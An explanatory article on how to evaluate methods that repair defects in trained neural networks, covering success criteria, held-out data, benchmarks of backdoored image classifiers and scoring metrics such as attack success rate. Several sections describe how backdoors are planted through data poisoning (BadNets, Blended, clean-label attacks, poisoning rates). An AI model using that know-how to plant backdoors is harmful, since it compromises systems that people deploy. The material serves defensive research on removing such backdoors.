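# How to evaluate methods that repair defects in trained neural networks

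## What a repair is and what an evaluation must show

Neural network repair means changing the weights or structure of a trained network to remove a defect, which is a systematic wrong behaviour, without retraining the network from scratch. The methods come mainly from software engineering and computer security, and researchers have tried most of them on image classifiers. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) collected 36 published methods just for correcting wrong predictions. An evaluation must show whether the defect is gone, including on inputs the repair did not use, and whether the network still does its ordinary job.

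### Trained networks and the case against retraining

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its answer. Between input and answer lie layers of small computing units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by a set of numbers, its weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. With ReLU, a common choice of function, a negative sum becomes zero and a positive sum passes through unchanged, so on any given input some neurons are active and the others dormant. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, write a whole layer as

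a_i = φ_i(w_i · a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_i stands for the outputs of layer i, w_i for its weights, b_i for the constants and φ_i for the non-linear function.

A training algorithm sets the network's weights. It repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so when the network goes wrong there is no faulty line of code to look for.

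The obvious remedy is to retrain the network with the failures added to the training data, but Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) explain in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that an owner may be unable to do this. Training even SqueezeNet, a small image classifier with 727,626 parameters, takes days or weeks. The original data may be private medical records, someone's intellectual property, or lost, and privacy rules oblige some companies to delete it. An owner who got the network from a third party may never have had the data (*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, 2021).

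Retraining may also fail to correct the failure, and it may break something that used to work. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) therefore presents repair as a temporary patch for a network already in use, until its owner can retrain it properly. *RepTran* (2026) similarly treats retraining as the way to improve overall performance when time and data allow, and repair as the way to make controlled improvements when they do not. Repair can also break things that used to work, and a good part of the evaluator's work is checking whether it has.

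### Five kinds of defect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a network that appears only when an input carries a trigger. Liu and colleagues reproduced one in a face recogniser. They pasted a particular pair of sunglasses onto the training photographs of 180 people and relabelled those photographs as one target person. The trained network identified every test face wearing the sunglasses as the target, but it recognised ordinary faces with 97.8% accuracy, so testing it only on ordinary faces would not have revealed the backdoor.

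Networks can misclassify images that no attacker has altered. Sotoudeh and Thakur show a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labels "sea lion" with 99% confidence. A single error like this is hardly a defect, but such errors cluster. A nine-class version of the network correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images but only 18.6% of a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong.

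An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that somebody has deliberately altered. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the prediction to one the attacker wants. For instance, faint noise added to a picture of a cat can make the network label it "dog". The attacker acts after training and, unlike with a backdoor, does not need to have tampered with the network beforehand.

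Some networks must satisfy a property over a whole region of possible inputs. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the situation and chooses among five advisories, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists ten properties to check them against. An owner might require, for example, that a network never advise a turn towards an intruder within a certain distance. A single input that produces such advice violates the property, and the region contains infinitely many inputs.

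The last kind is unfair treatment of groups. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The probability of a favourable prediction differed by 1.30 percentage points between women and men, which exceeded the limit of 1 point. They chose that limit for illustration and call it probably too strict for real use. The network may well be accurate by the usual measure and still fail this test, because the defect appears only when groups are compared.

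### Two conditions for success

For all these defects the repair problem has the same form. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, write f for the defective network, f′ for the repaired one and V for a measure of the violation, such as the share of triggered inputs that end up in the attacker's target class. A successful repair satisfies both

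V(f′) ≤ τ

and

Acc(f′) ≥ Acc(f) − ε

where Acc is clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The threshold τ is the largest violation the owner will accept, and the tolerance ε is the largest loss of clean accuracy.

Either condition is trivial to meet alone. Suppose a network has ten equally common classes, 92% clean accuracy and a backdoor that sends 98% of triggered images to the class "airplane", and that τ is 5% and ε is 2 percentage points. Leaving the network alone does not change clean accuracy, so the second condition holds, but the backdoor still works. Replacing it with a network that answers "ship" to everything reduces the violation to zero, because no triggered image is classified as "airplane", but clean accuracy falls to 10%. A constant answer can also satisfy a fairness requirement, since it treats all groups alike, and even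 some safety properties. For example, one of the ACAS Xu rules permits either of two advisories, so a network that always issues one of them can never break it.

Real methods tend either to fix the defects and damage other behaviour, or to preserve other behaviour and fix little. Sotoudeh and Thakur used several methods to repair a network that classified 18.6% of 752 hard photographs correctly. Plain fine-tuning, a short spell of further training, continued until every photograph was correct, and accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 13.4 or 15.4 points depending on the settings. A cautious variant, which adjusted one layer and stopped early, gained 0.4 points on ordinary images but barely changed accuracy on the hard photographs, leaving it at 18.2% or 19.4%. Their own method corrected all 752 and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 points.

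Whether 5.3 points is a success depends on the tolerance ε. All of these repairs fail if ε is 2 points, and one passes if it is 6. The network's owner should choose the thresholds, and may reasonably accept a small remaining violation in a photo-sorting program but none in an aircraft. It is much better to set the thresholds before seeing any results, because almost any repair looks adequate if they are chosen to fit it.

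The accuracy condition also stands in for a stricter one. Sun, Sun and colleagues ask in principle for the repaired network that disagrees with the original on as few inputs as possible, but in their experiments they compare the two networks' accuracies. A repair that breaks three correct answers in every hundred and fixes three wrong ones leaves accuracy unchanged, even though the two networks disagree on six inputs in a hundred.

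### How the methods work

Fine-tuning briefly continues training on a small set of examples, often clean ones with correct labels. It takes little compute, but because it can adjust every weight in the network, it can also disrupt behaviour unrelated to the defect.

To prune a network, Liu and colleagues run clean inputs through it, delete the neurons that respond least, and stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount. This assumes that a backdoor tends to occupy neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. An attacker who expects pruning can force the backdoor and the ordinary task onto the same neurons, so Liu and colleagues fine-tune the network after pruning it.

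Search methods first look for the weights most likely to be responsible for the failures and then try new values for them. Arachne, by Sohn and colleagues, picks weights in the last layer that both influence the output strongly and contribute most to the error. It then scores each candidate set of values by how many failures the set corrects and how many correct answers it keeps.

Sotoudeh and Thakur repair networks by constraint solving. They write the required outputs as inequalities and use a solver to find the smallest change to one layer that satisfies them all. To make this tractable, they alter the network's structure so that changing a weight no longer changes which neurons are active. The solver either returns a repair that provably meets the specification or proves that no change to that layer can.

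Freezing methods find the neurons that cause the unwanted behaviour and hold their outputs constant for every input, without changing the weights.

The newest family of methods uses a language model as an agent to make the repair. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave an agent vision models that might have broken during transfer to a new system, for example because a converter had stored some weights in the wrong order. The agent could read the weights, run the model a limited number of times, and edit the weights directly. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, counting a model as repaired if it regained at least 80% of its lost performance, and left all 21 healthy models unchanged. Including healthy models makes the test more useful, because a method that edits every model it receives can harm those that had no fault. But *WeightBench* (2026), a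 benchmark of the same skill, concludes that language models still lack the precision to patch weights without serious collateral damage.

A repair with a solver's guarantee still needs testing, because the guarantee covers only what the specification covers. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an ACAS Xu network so that the specified property provably holds on ten two-dimensional slices of its five-dimensional input space. They then tested the repaired network on 5,466 other inputs where the original had violated the property, and it still violated the property on 290 of them.

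### Three sets of data

That experiment used the three sets of inputs that any evaluation needs. The repair set holds the examples the method may use, here the ten slices. The held-out defect set holds inputs that trigger the same defect but that the method never receives, here the 5,466 other violations. The clean test set holds ordinary inputs, also kept from the method, which the evaluator uses to measure how much the repair has worsened the network's performance on them. Sotoudeh and Thakur used another 5,466 inputs for this, all of which the original network had handled correctly.

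Leaving out either of the last two measurements would have changed the verdict. Fine-tuning did slightly better than the solver on the held-out violations, leaving 216 inputs wrong compared with the solver's 290. But it also broke 650 inputs that had been correct, while the solver broke none.

Sometimes nobody can build a held-out defect set. The 752 hard photographs share no feature that a repair could be expected to carry over to new images, so Sotoudeh and Thakur report no generalization figure for them. Such an experiment can show that a method fixes a given list of errors, but it gives no reason to expect the repaired network to do better on new hard photographs.

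The sets used for repair and evaluation must not overlap. Suppose a backdoor repair is tested on 1,000 triggered images, 500 of which were also in the repair set. A method that only memorises the right answers for those 500 can lower the measured attack success rate from 100% to 50%, even though the backdoor works as well as before on new triggered images. Overlap with the clean test set can also inflate a method's score, since many methods use clean inputs during repair and try to keep the answers on those particular inputs correct.

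Researchers usually divide the data that the network did not see in training, using one part for repair and the other for evaluation. Sohn and colleagues split the test set in half, took the failures to repair from one half and measured accuracy on the other. Sun, Chen and colleagues used 1,000 test images to remove backdoors and tested the attack on the rest. But You and colleagues found published methods that used part of the test data for the repair itself, or used the test set to evaluate candidates during the repair.

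The second practice is easier to fall into because the repair method itself never uses the test images. If a researcher produces ten repaired networks and reports the one that scores best on the test set, some of its lead is luck. The 5.3-point loss quoted above is a mild case. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried repairing each of ten layers, succeeded for seven, and listed the repair with the smallest loss, which they selected using the same images that they used to measure the loss. You et al. avoid this problem by using a separate validation set. For one of their image classifiers, they used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation, 5,000 for repair and 5,000 for the final test, and they chose among repaired versions using only the validation images.

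Evaluators often make defective inputs by altering ordinary ones, for instance by adding a trigger or artificial fog. A triggered image is not really unseen if its clean original was in the repair set. The held-out defect set and the clean test set can safely share originals, however, because the repair method uses neither set. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested repairs on 10,000 handwritten digits and on foggy copies of the same digits. One repair raised accuracy on the foggy copies from 19.5% to 65.5% and lowered accuracy on the clean digits by 5.9 percentage points.

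## Choosing the defective models to test on

An evaluator can test a repair method on a network with a deliberately planted defect, usually a backdoor, or on an ordinary trained network, using the mistakes it already makes. An evaluator who planted the defect knows exactly what it is and can produce as many examples of it as the test requires, whereas nobody can say with certainty why an ordinary network mistakes a fox squirrel for a sea lion.

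### Two early evaluations

Zhao, Zhu, Chen and Zhang published the repair method AI-Lancet in 2021 and tested it on both backdoors and general defects, using five datasets and seven architectures (arrangements of a network's layers). According to *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024), AI-Lancet locates the region of a misclassified image that causes the error, removes it to make a companion image, and compares how the network processes the two. It then switches off the neurons that contribute most to the difference, in stages, to find the ones that induce the error. Finally, it either reverses the sign of those neurons' values, which requires no training data, or fine-tunes only those neurons on extra examples.

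The procedure suits a trigger in one corner of the image. It is less clear what the companion image should leave out when the trigger covers the whole image, or when there is no trigger and the network confuses two animals. An evaluator who tests only corner patches will not find out whether this matters.

*NNrepair* (2021), which repairs one layer with a constraint solver, also covered several defects: low accuracy, backdoors and weakness to adversarial examples. For low accuracy, it used two networks that read MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The "low-quality" network had a test accuracy of 96.34% and the "high-quality" one 98.89%. A third network, for small colour photographs, had 890,000 parameters and an accuracy of 81.04%. These networks are small and only modestly accurate, so success on them is weak evidence of success on larger ones.

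### Making a backdoored network

The first step is to choose a dataset and an architecture. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten equally common classes such as airplane and ship. Most of the architectures are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. VGG networks simply stack these convolutional layers, while ResNets add shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and computes how they relate to one another.

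Next comes the trigger. Evaluators draw mainly on these attacks:

- BadNets pastes a small visible patch onto the image, always the same one.
- Blended mixes a faint second image into the whole photograph. Each new pixel is (1 − α) times the original plus α times the trigger, so with α = 0.2 a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120.
- WaNet adds nothing to the image. It bends the picture slightly, and people rarely notice.
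- Input-Aware uses a second network to generate a different trigger for every image. These triggers are often easy to see.
- Clean-label attacks, such as LC, SIG and Narcissus, alter only training images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct and someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, also sorts attacks by what the attacker must control. For BadNets, Blended, LC and SIG, the attacker only needs to tamper with the training data. WaNet and Input-Aware require control of the training itself, so they correspond to the case where an owner downloads a finished network from a stranger.

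The evaluator then poisons part of the training set. If M of the N training images carry the trigger, the poisoning rate is M/N. At a rate of 5%, 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry the trigger. If the target class is "airplane" and the evaluator picks the images at random, about 250 will already be airplanes and the other 2,250 will get a false label. A clean-label attack has to take all 2,500 from the 5,000 airplanes, so its rate can never exceed 10%. This limit tightens as the number of classes grows. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out that poisoning an entire class of the 100-class CIFAR-100 affects only 1% of the dataset. For ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they could not match the other attacks' rates with a clean-label attack.

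The choice of images to poison also matters. Wu and colleagues compared ways of selecting them and found clear differences in attack success at a poisoning rate of 1%, but little difference at 10%. Testing one backdoored network per setting therefore provides little evidence for a conclusion about low rates.

Many evaluations use the same target class in every experiment, although results for one class may not hold for another. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) uses class 0 in its main experiments and repeats the CIFAR-100 experiments with classes 3 and 6. Some attacks have no single target class. In the "all-to-all" version of BadNets, the wrong label depends on the image's true class.

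After training, and before any repair, the evaluator has to confirm that the network is accurate on ordinary images and that the backdoor works. The natural comparison for accuracy is a network with the same architecture trained on clean data. To test the backdoor, the evaluator adds the trigger to test images outside the target class (9,000 images on CIFAR-10) and measures the attack success rate (ASR). The trigger should be in the same position as during training. When Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a patch in the top left corner, a patch in the top right corner also activated the backdoor, but a patch in either bottom corner did not.

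Backdoor attacks do not always work. Abad and colleagues measured the ASR of several attacks before applying any defence. On MNIST, AdvDoor, which uses a single adversarial pattern as the trigger for every image, had an average ASR between 2.7% and 5.9%, depending on the architecture. On three of the four architectures, a repair method that did nothing would leave the ASR below 5%. Narcissus never exceeded 0.2% on MNIST. An attack can also succeed but reduce clean accuracy too much. WaNet reached an ASR of 99.9% on one MNIST network but lowered its clean accuracy from 99.1% to 76.8%, which an owner would surely notice. Abad and colleagues left ineffective attacks out of their comparisons. They also report that many published papers never give the ASR before the defence, so readers cannot tell how much of a low final ASR is due to the repair.

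Even a network with no backdoor has an attack success rate slightly above zero. A clean CIFAR-10 network with 93.65% accuracy misclassifies 6.35% of images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.7% of images from other classes to the target class, so a repair should not be expected to bring the rate much below that.

### BackdoorBench and the effect of the dataset

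Results are hard to compare when research groups build their test networks differently. Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench to provide a common set of them. They first presented it at a conference in 2022 and have since extended it. Their code implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, though some of the defences filter the training data or screen inputs while the network is in use, instead of repairing the network. Anyone can download the poisoned data and the backdoored networks, so researchers can test a new method on the same defective models as earlier ones.

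The experiments cover less than the code does. They pair 12 attacks with 16 defences, which gives 192 pairs per setting. Each setting combines one of four datasets, one of four architectures and one of five poisoning rates (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%). Testing every pair in every setting would take 15,360 evaluations, and Wu and colleagues report 11,492, about three quarters of them.

For each dataset and architecture they give the accuracy of a normally trained network, which tells an evaluator what an undamaged model should achieve:

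| Dataset | Classes | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-tiny | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | Images for training | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.56% | 92.40% | 93.65% | 92.09% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 98.84% | 97.60% | 98.11% | 98.01% | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 84.59% | 73.46% | 70.97% | 66.48% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 76.98% | 66.11% | 57.81% | 44.94% | 100,000 | 10,000 |

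PreAct-ResNet18 is a variant of ResNet, and ConvNeXt-tiny is a newer convolutional design. Wu and colleagues deliberately trained without the usual refinements, so these figures are well below the best results on the same data.

They find that most defences score much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets, and this is their main finding about datasets. The score combines the fall in ASR with any loss of clean accuracy, and the results they discuss are for PreAct-ResNet18 at a poisoning rate of 5%. They conclude that future work needs larger datasets. Tiny ImageNet differs from the others in several respects at once, so the cause of the low scores is hard to establish. A shortage of examples per class probably doesn't fully explain them, since CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images per class and defences score better on it.

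After a defence, a triggered image may escape the target class but still get a wrong label. Wu and colleagues also found that this happened least on CIFAR-10, then GTSRB, then CIFAR-100, and most on Tiny ImageNet, which is also the order of the number of classes. They infer that the true label is harder to recover when there are more candidates. But ordinary errors explain part of the gap. Even a perfectly repaired PreAct-ResNet18 would misclassify about 42% of Tiny ImageNet photographs, because a clean one does. Accuracy cannot explain the whole ordering, since clean networks do better on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. Anyone comparing recovery across datasets should measure it against clean accuracy on each dataset, not against 100%.

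The choice of attack also matters. BadNets is the easiest test available, so beating it alone is weak evidence that a method works. Most defences did well against BadNets, but Blended, which dates from the same year, resisted most of them on all four datasets.

Above a certain poisoning rate, backdoors became easier for several methods to remove. With methods that fine-tune on clean data, the ASR left after the repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined this for the clean-label attack LC. At a rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had almost nothing to correct and hardly changed the weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights more and removed the backdoor. The 10% rate is also unusual for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 because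 it uses up every training image of the target class. An evaluator who tests only at 10% because it seems the hardest case may therefore be choosing one of the easier ones.

### Networks whose faulty neurons are known

A repair method can fail to remove a backdoor because it picked the wrong neurons, or because it picked the right ones and changed them badly. The attack success rate (ASR) alone doesn't distinguish between these failures. Evaluators can tell them apart with *BDefects4NN* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a database of 1,654 backdoored networks, because the people who planted each backdoor chose which neurons would carry it.

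They start from a clean network and rank the neurons in each layer by how much each contributes to the predictions. A neuron here means a whole convolutional filter, and VGG-16 has 4,224 of them. Then they select groups of neurons that span the layers. The smallest groups, called narrow, take one or two neurons per layer, and the others take 5%, 10% or 20%. They work down the ranking to get 55 groups for each network.

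Xiao and colleagues next plant a backdoor in each group of neurons. For BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN (which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons), they fine-tune only the group and the final classification layer on poisoned data. For SRA, they train a small separate network to respond to the trigger and replace the group with it. Finally, they silence the group and keep the network only if the ASR falls by more than 50 percentage points. Across three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB), four architectures and the four attacks, 1,654 of 2,640 candidates passed.

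Silencing the planted neurons lowered the ASR by 88.8 points on average and clean accuracy by 10.1, which is good evidence that the backdoor is mostly in the neurons where Xiao and colleagues planted it. It is not confined to them, since the data-poisoning attacks also changed the classification layer. Silencing all the other neurons weakens the backdoor too, though largely because the network can then no longer recognise anything.

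To score how well a method finds the planted neurons, they use a weighted version of the Jaccard index, a standard measure of the overlap between two sets:

WJI = (sum of RC_i over the planted neurons found) × |S_fault| / |S_fault ∪ S_loc|

Here S_fault is the set of planted neurons, S_loc is the set the method identifies, and RC_i is neuron i's share of the total contribution to the backdoor. Suppose there are ten planted neurons and a method identifies ten, five of them correctly. The two sets together contain 15 distinct neurons. If the five correct neurons account for 80% of the backdoor's effect, the score is 0.8 × 10/15, or 53%. If they account for only 20%, the score is 13%.

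Xiao and colleagues tested six methods of finding faulty neurons. They gave each method the same 5% of the clean training data, then fine-tuned the neurons it identified. The table shows averages on CIFAR-10. The last column is the drop in ASR, in percentage points, and the last row shows the results when the correct neurons are supplied to the repair method.

| Method | Neurons it suspects | Localization score | Time | Drop in ASR |
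|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | Those whose weights amplify small changes most | 41.8% | 6 s | 90.3 |
| ANP | Those most sensitive to hostile changes in their weights | 36.1% | 389 s | 85.6 |
| SLICER | Those that contribute least on clean images | 12.5% | 2,474 s | 32.6 |
| deepmufl | Those that tests on altered copies of the network point to | 7.2% | 22,830 s | 34.7 |
| NC | Those that respond most to a reconstructed trigger | 6.0% | 716 s | 3.9 |
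| FP | Those least active on clean images | 2.3% | 10 s | 1.7 |
| Perfect localization | The planted neurons | 100% | – | 93.2 |

The scores are low even though Xiao and colleagues made the test easier by telling the methods how many neurons to report in each layer. They did not do this for NC and FP, because those methods examine only the next-to-last layer. That limit alone keeps them from scoring well on a backdoor that runs through the whole network. CLP's score fell from 81.8% on narrow groups to 18.8% on the largest, a decline that its average does not show.

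Xiao and colleagues conclude that accurate localization improves repair. The ranking in the table broadly supports this, but their detailed results show a loose link. On the largest groups, CLP and SLICER have similar localization scores, 18.8% and 16.7%. Fine-tuning the neurons that CLP identified lowered the ASR by 83.2 points, close to the 90.2 achieved with perfect localization, while fine-tuning those that SLICER identified lowered it by 47.5. So a method can miss most of the planted neurons and still break the backdoor, presumably because interrupting the path at the right places is enough.

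With perfect localization, pruning a narrow group of neurons cut the attack success rate by about 95 points and barely reduced clean accuracy. Pruning the largest groups was equally effective against the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy by about 46 points. Since the method had exactly the right neurons, better localization could not have prevented that loss. Fine-tuning the same neurons instead slightly improved accuracy. An experiment on an ordinary backdoored network could not have shown that pruning caused the loss, because nobody knows the right neurons in such a network.

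The database is an imperfect stand-in for real attacks. Many of its networks are visibly damaged before repair. Clean CIFAR-10 networks averaged 89.9% accuracy, but those with the largest planted groups averaged between 59% and 72%, depending on the architecture. A real attacker would be unlikely to release such a network, and a repair that raises its accuracy may only be undoing damage from the planting. The selection rule also discarded over a third of the candidates for lacking a sufficiently concentrated backdoor. This favours methods that look for a group of neurons responsible for the backdoor, but an attacker who poisons the data and trains the whole network in the usual way may not produce such a group.

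Most of the six methods also don't transfer beyond classifiers. Xiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a lane-detection network, using two traffic cones as the trigger. Only FP could be applied, because such a network has no classes. The cones turned the predicted direction of travel by an average of 24.8 degrees, and pruning with FP reduced this by only 8.5 degrees.

NIST's TrojAI collection contains both clean and backdoored networks, which its users try to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues consider it unsuitable for testing localization because its backdoors come from training the entire network, which may alter every neuron. It could still supply defective networks for testing whole repairs, and clean ones as controls. Few researchers use such controls, and most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss how the defence affects a clean network.

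### What researchers actually test on

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 60% of the defences act on a network after training, as repairs do, so their figures cover a somewhat wider field than repair.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. In their conclusion, Abad and colleagues write that 73% were tested *only* on those first two datasets. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that most defences use three datasets, so the weaker claim is safer to quote. Even the weaker claim is a concern, because MNIST consists of small grey digits on which almost any network exceeds 98% accuracy, and a method can succeed there without showing that it works on photographs of a useful size.

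The networks are similarly uniform. ResNets are the most common, and most papers test one to three types of architecture. Tests on ResNets alone would not reveal that some repair methods rely on features of a particular design. For example, Wu and colleagues note that ANP and two other pruning methods need batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside many convolutional networks and which vision transformers usually lack.

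BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks, and the five most popular all date from 2021 or earlier. Most attacks in the survey use false labels and visible triggers. Only nine of the survey's 183 papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and just 58% or so of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The usual poisoning rates of 1% and 5% are reasonable, but many papers use an arbitrary rate.

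Much of this is understandable, because small datasets take less computing time and a new method has to be run on the same tests as earlier ones to be compared with them. Abad and colleagues' own experiments, which also covered ImageNet-1K, took more than 170 days of computing time. They advise varying the tests rather than adding more of the same. An evaluator who can test only six backdoored networks would learn more from two datasets of different difficulty, a ResNet and a vision transformer, and a few dissimilar triggers than from six versions of BadNets on CIFAR-10.

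### Planted and natural defects compared

Planting a defect has large practical advantages. Software can add the trigger to any test image, so the held-out defect set is easy to build and every label in it is certain. The evaluator can also train the same architecture without the poison to see what a perfect repair would look like. Natural errors have no such reference model, because a network that never had them would be a different and better network.

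The drawback is that a planted backdoor may be unusually easy to remove, because it is one simple rule that the network learns on top of its ordinary task. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), which introduced ANP, reports that plain fine-tuning at a high learning rate (with large adjustments to the weights) reduced the ASR of a Blended backdoor to 10.2%, with a clean accuracy of 88.98%. ANP reduced the ASR to 0.46%, with a clean accuracy of 93.44%. Natural errors have many unrelated causes, and fixing some may not help with the rest. The errors on hard photographs in the SqueezeNet experiment were of this kind, and plain fine-tuning did far more damage there. The two experiments used different networks and data, so the contrast is only suggestive, but success against backdoors is poor evidence that a method can fix ordinary mistakes.

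Most owners face natural defects, but these make the results harder to interpret. Some of the "errors" may be wrong labels, so a repair that makes the network agree with every label has not necessarily improved it. A weak network may also just need more training. The low-quality digit classifier in *NNrepair* made about 366 errors on 10,000 test digits, and the high-quality one made about 111. If a repair closes part of that gap, the evaluator should check whether continued training on the same data would have done the same.

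Artificial corruptions fall in between. *ArchRepair* (2021) takes its defects from a standard benchmark of 15 image corruptions. The labels are certain because software alters photographs whose content is already known, and the corruptions resemble conditions a camera might meet outdoors. The choice of corruptions may bias the result, as *ArchRepair* acknowledges, and a method that copes with these 15 may not cope with others. An evaluator can test for that by using some corruptions, such as fog, for the repair and keeping others, such as snow, for the held-out defect set.

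## Scoring the removal of a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR), clean accuracy and robust accuracy are percentages that describe how well a repair has removed a backdoor. Researchers often combine them into one number, but the most common way of doing so can give a ruined network a better score than an unrepaired one.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) defines the attack success rate as a conditional probability:

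ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test image, y its true label, T the function that adds the trigger, f the network and t the target class. The condition after the bar excludes images whose true label is the target class.

If the target class is "airplane", a triggered photograph of a real airplane can't show whether the backdoor works, because a healthy network would also classify it as an airplane. Suppose a repaired CIFAR-10 network has 94% accuracy and ignores the trigger completely. Like a clean network, it would still misclassify about 60 of the 9,000 non-airplane images as airplanes, giving an attack success rate (ASR) of about 0.7%. Including the 1,000 airplane images would add 940 correct classifications to the count and raise the ASR to 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%, even though the repair had removed the backdoor completely.

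Not every paper says that it excludes images of the target class when computing ASR. Sun, Chen and colleagues do, but Abad and colleagues divide by "the number of triggered inputs" without saying which images those are, and Wu and colleagues are no more specific. The latter two groups' software may well exclude the target class, but a reader comparing ASRs from two papers on ten-class data should check whether both exclude it before treating a difference of a few points as meaningful.

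A backdoor may also be meant only for images of one source class, such as stop signs. Measuring the ASR on that class alone can miss the trigger's effect on other classes. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) tested such backdoors on other classes and found that many of the networks also classified large numbers of those images as the target class when the trigger was present. An evaluator should therefore test the trigger on every class.

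*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) runs the same triggered images through the backdoored network and a matching clean one, and attributes only the difference in ASR to the backdoor. This control is useful because some triggers change an image so much that even a clean network may assign it to the target class, and that part of the ASR is not a failure of the repair.

The test set for clean accuracy includes the target class, since the network also has to recognise real airplanes. Surprisingly, Abad and colleagues found this basic measure in fewer than half of the papers they reviewed.

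### Disabling the trigger and recovering the label

Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that get their true label:

R-Acc = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y | y ≠ t ]

The name varies. *BDFirewall* (2025), which cleans suspicious images instead of changing the network, calls it poisoned sample accuracy and writes it as an average over the set D of triggered test images:

PA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ f(P(x_i)) = y_i ]

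The term 1[…] equals one when the answer is right and zero otherwise, and P is the cleaning step. To score a repair method, the evaluator drops P and replaces f with the repaired network.

When images of the target class are excluded, ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%, because the network assigns each image one label, which cannot be both the target and the true class. When those images are included, the sum can exceed 100%. For example, if the target class is "airplane" and 1,000 of 10,000 triggered images show airplanes, a network that labeled every image "airplane" would have an ASR of 100% and a robust accuracy of 10%.

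The attack success rate (ASR) and robust accuracy can easily add up to less than 100%, and the shortfall is the share of triggered images that get some other wrong label. For example, if a repaired model has an ASR of 3% and a robust accuracy of 90% on 9,000 triggered images, 270 images still go to the target class, 8,100 get the right label, and 630 get some other wrong label. If a sticker used to make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign and now makes it read "no entry", the car still misreads the sign, even though the attacker no longer controls the answer.

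Wu and colleagues plot robust accuracy against attack success rate. A repair that gave every triggered image either the target label or the true one would lie on the diagonal where the two rates add up to 100%, and the vertical distance below that line is the share of triggered images that get some other wrong label. In their results, this distance grew with the number of classes. To separate out ordinary errors, an evaluator can compare the repaired network's accuracy on the same images with and without the trigger. If it classifies 92% of them correctly without the trigger and 90% with it, the trigger still lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the other 8 points of error would occur without it.

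### Three composite scores

Let A, S and R stand for clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy before the repair, and A′, S′ and R′ for the same measures after it, all as fractions. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, introduced the defense effectiveness rate:

DER = [ max(0, S − S′) − max(0, A − A′) + 1 ] / 2

Wu and colleagues adopted it for BackdoorBench and added the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy:

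RIR = [ max(0, R′ − R) − max(0, A − A′) + 1 ] / 2

Adding one and halving puts both scores between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a network that has not changed. Many papers multiply by 100 and print 50 instead. Sun, Chen and colleagues use a plain sum, which they also apply to adversarial examples and unfairness:

Score = (A′ − A) − (S′ − S)

The main difference is that max(0, …) clips negative numbers to zero, so a repair gets no credit in DER or RIR for raising clean accuracy and no penalty in DER for raising the ASR.

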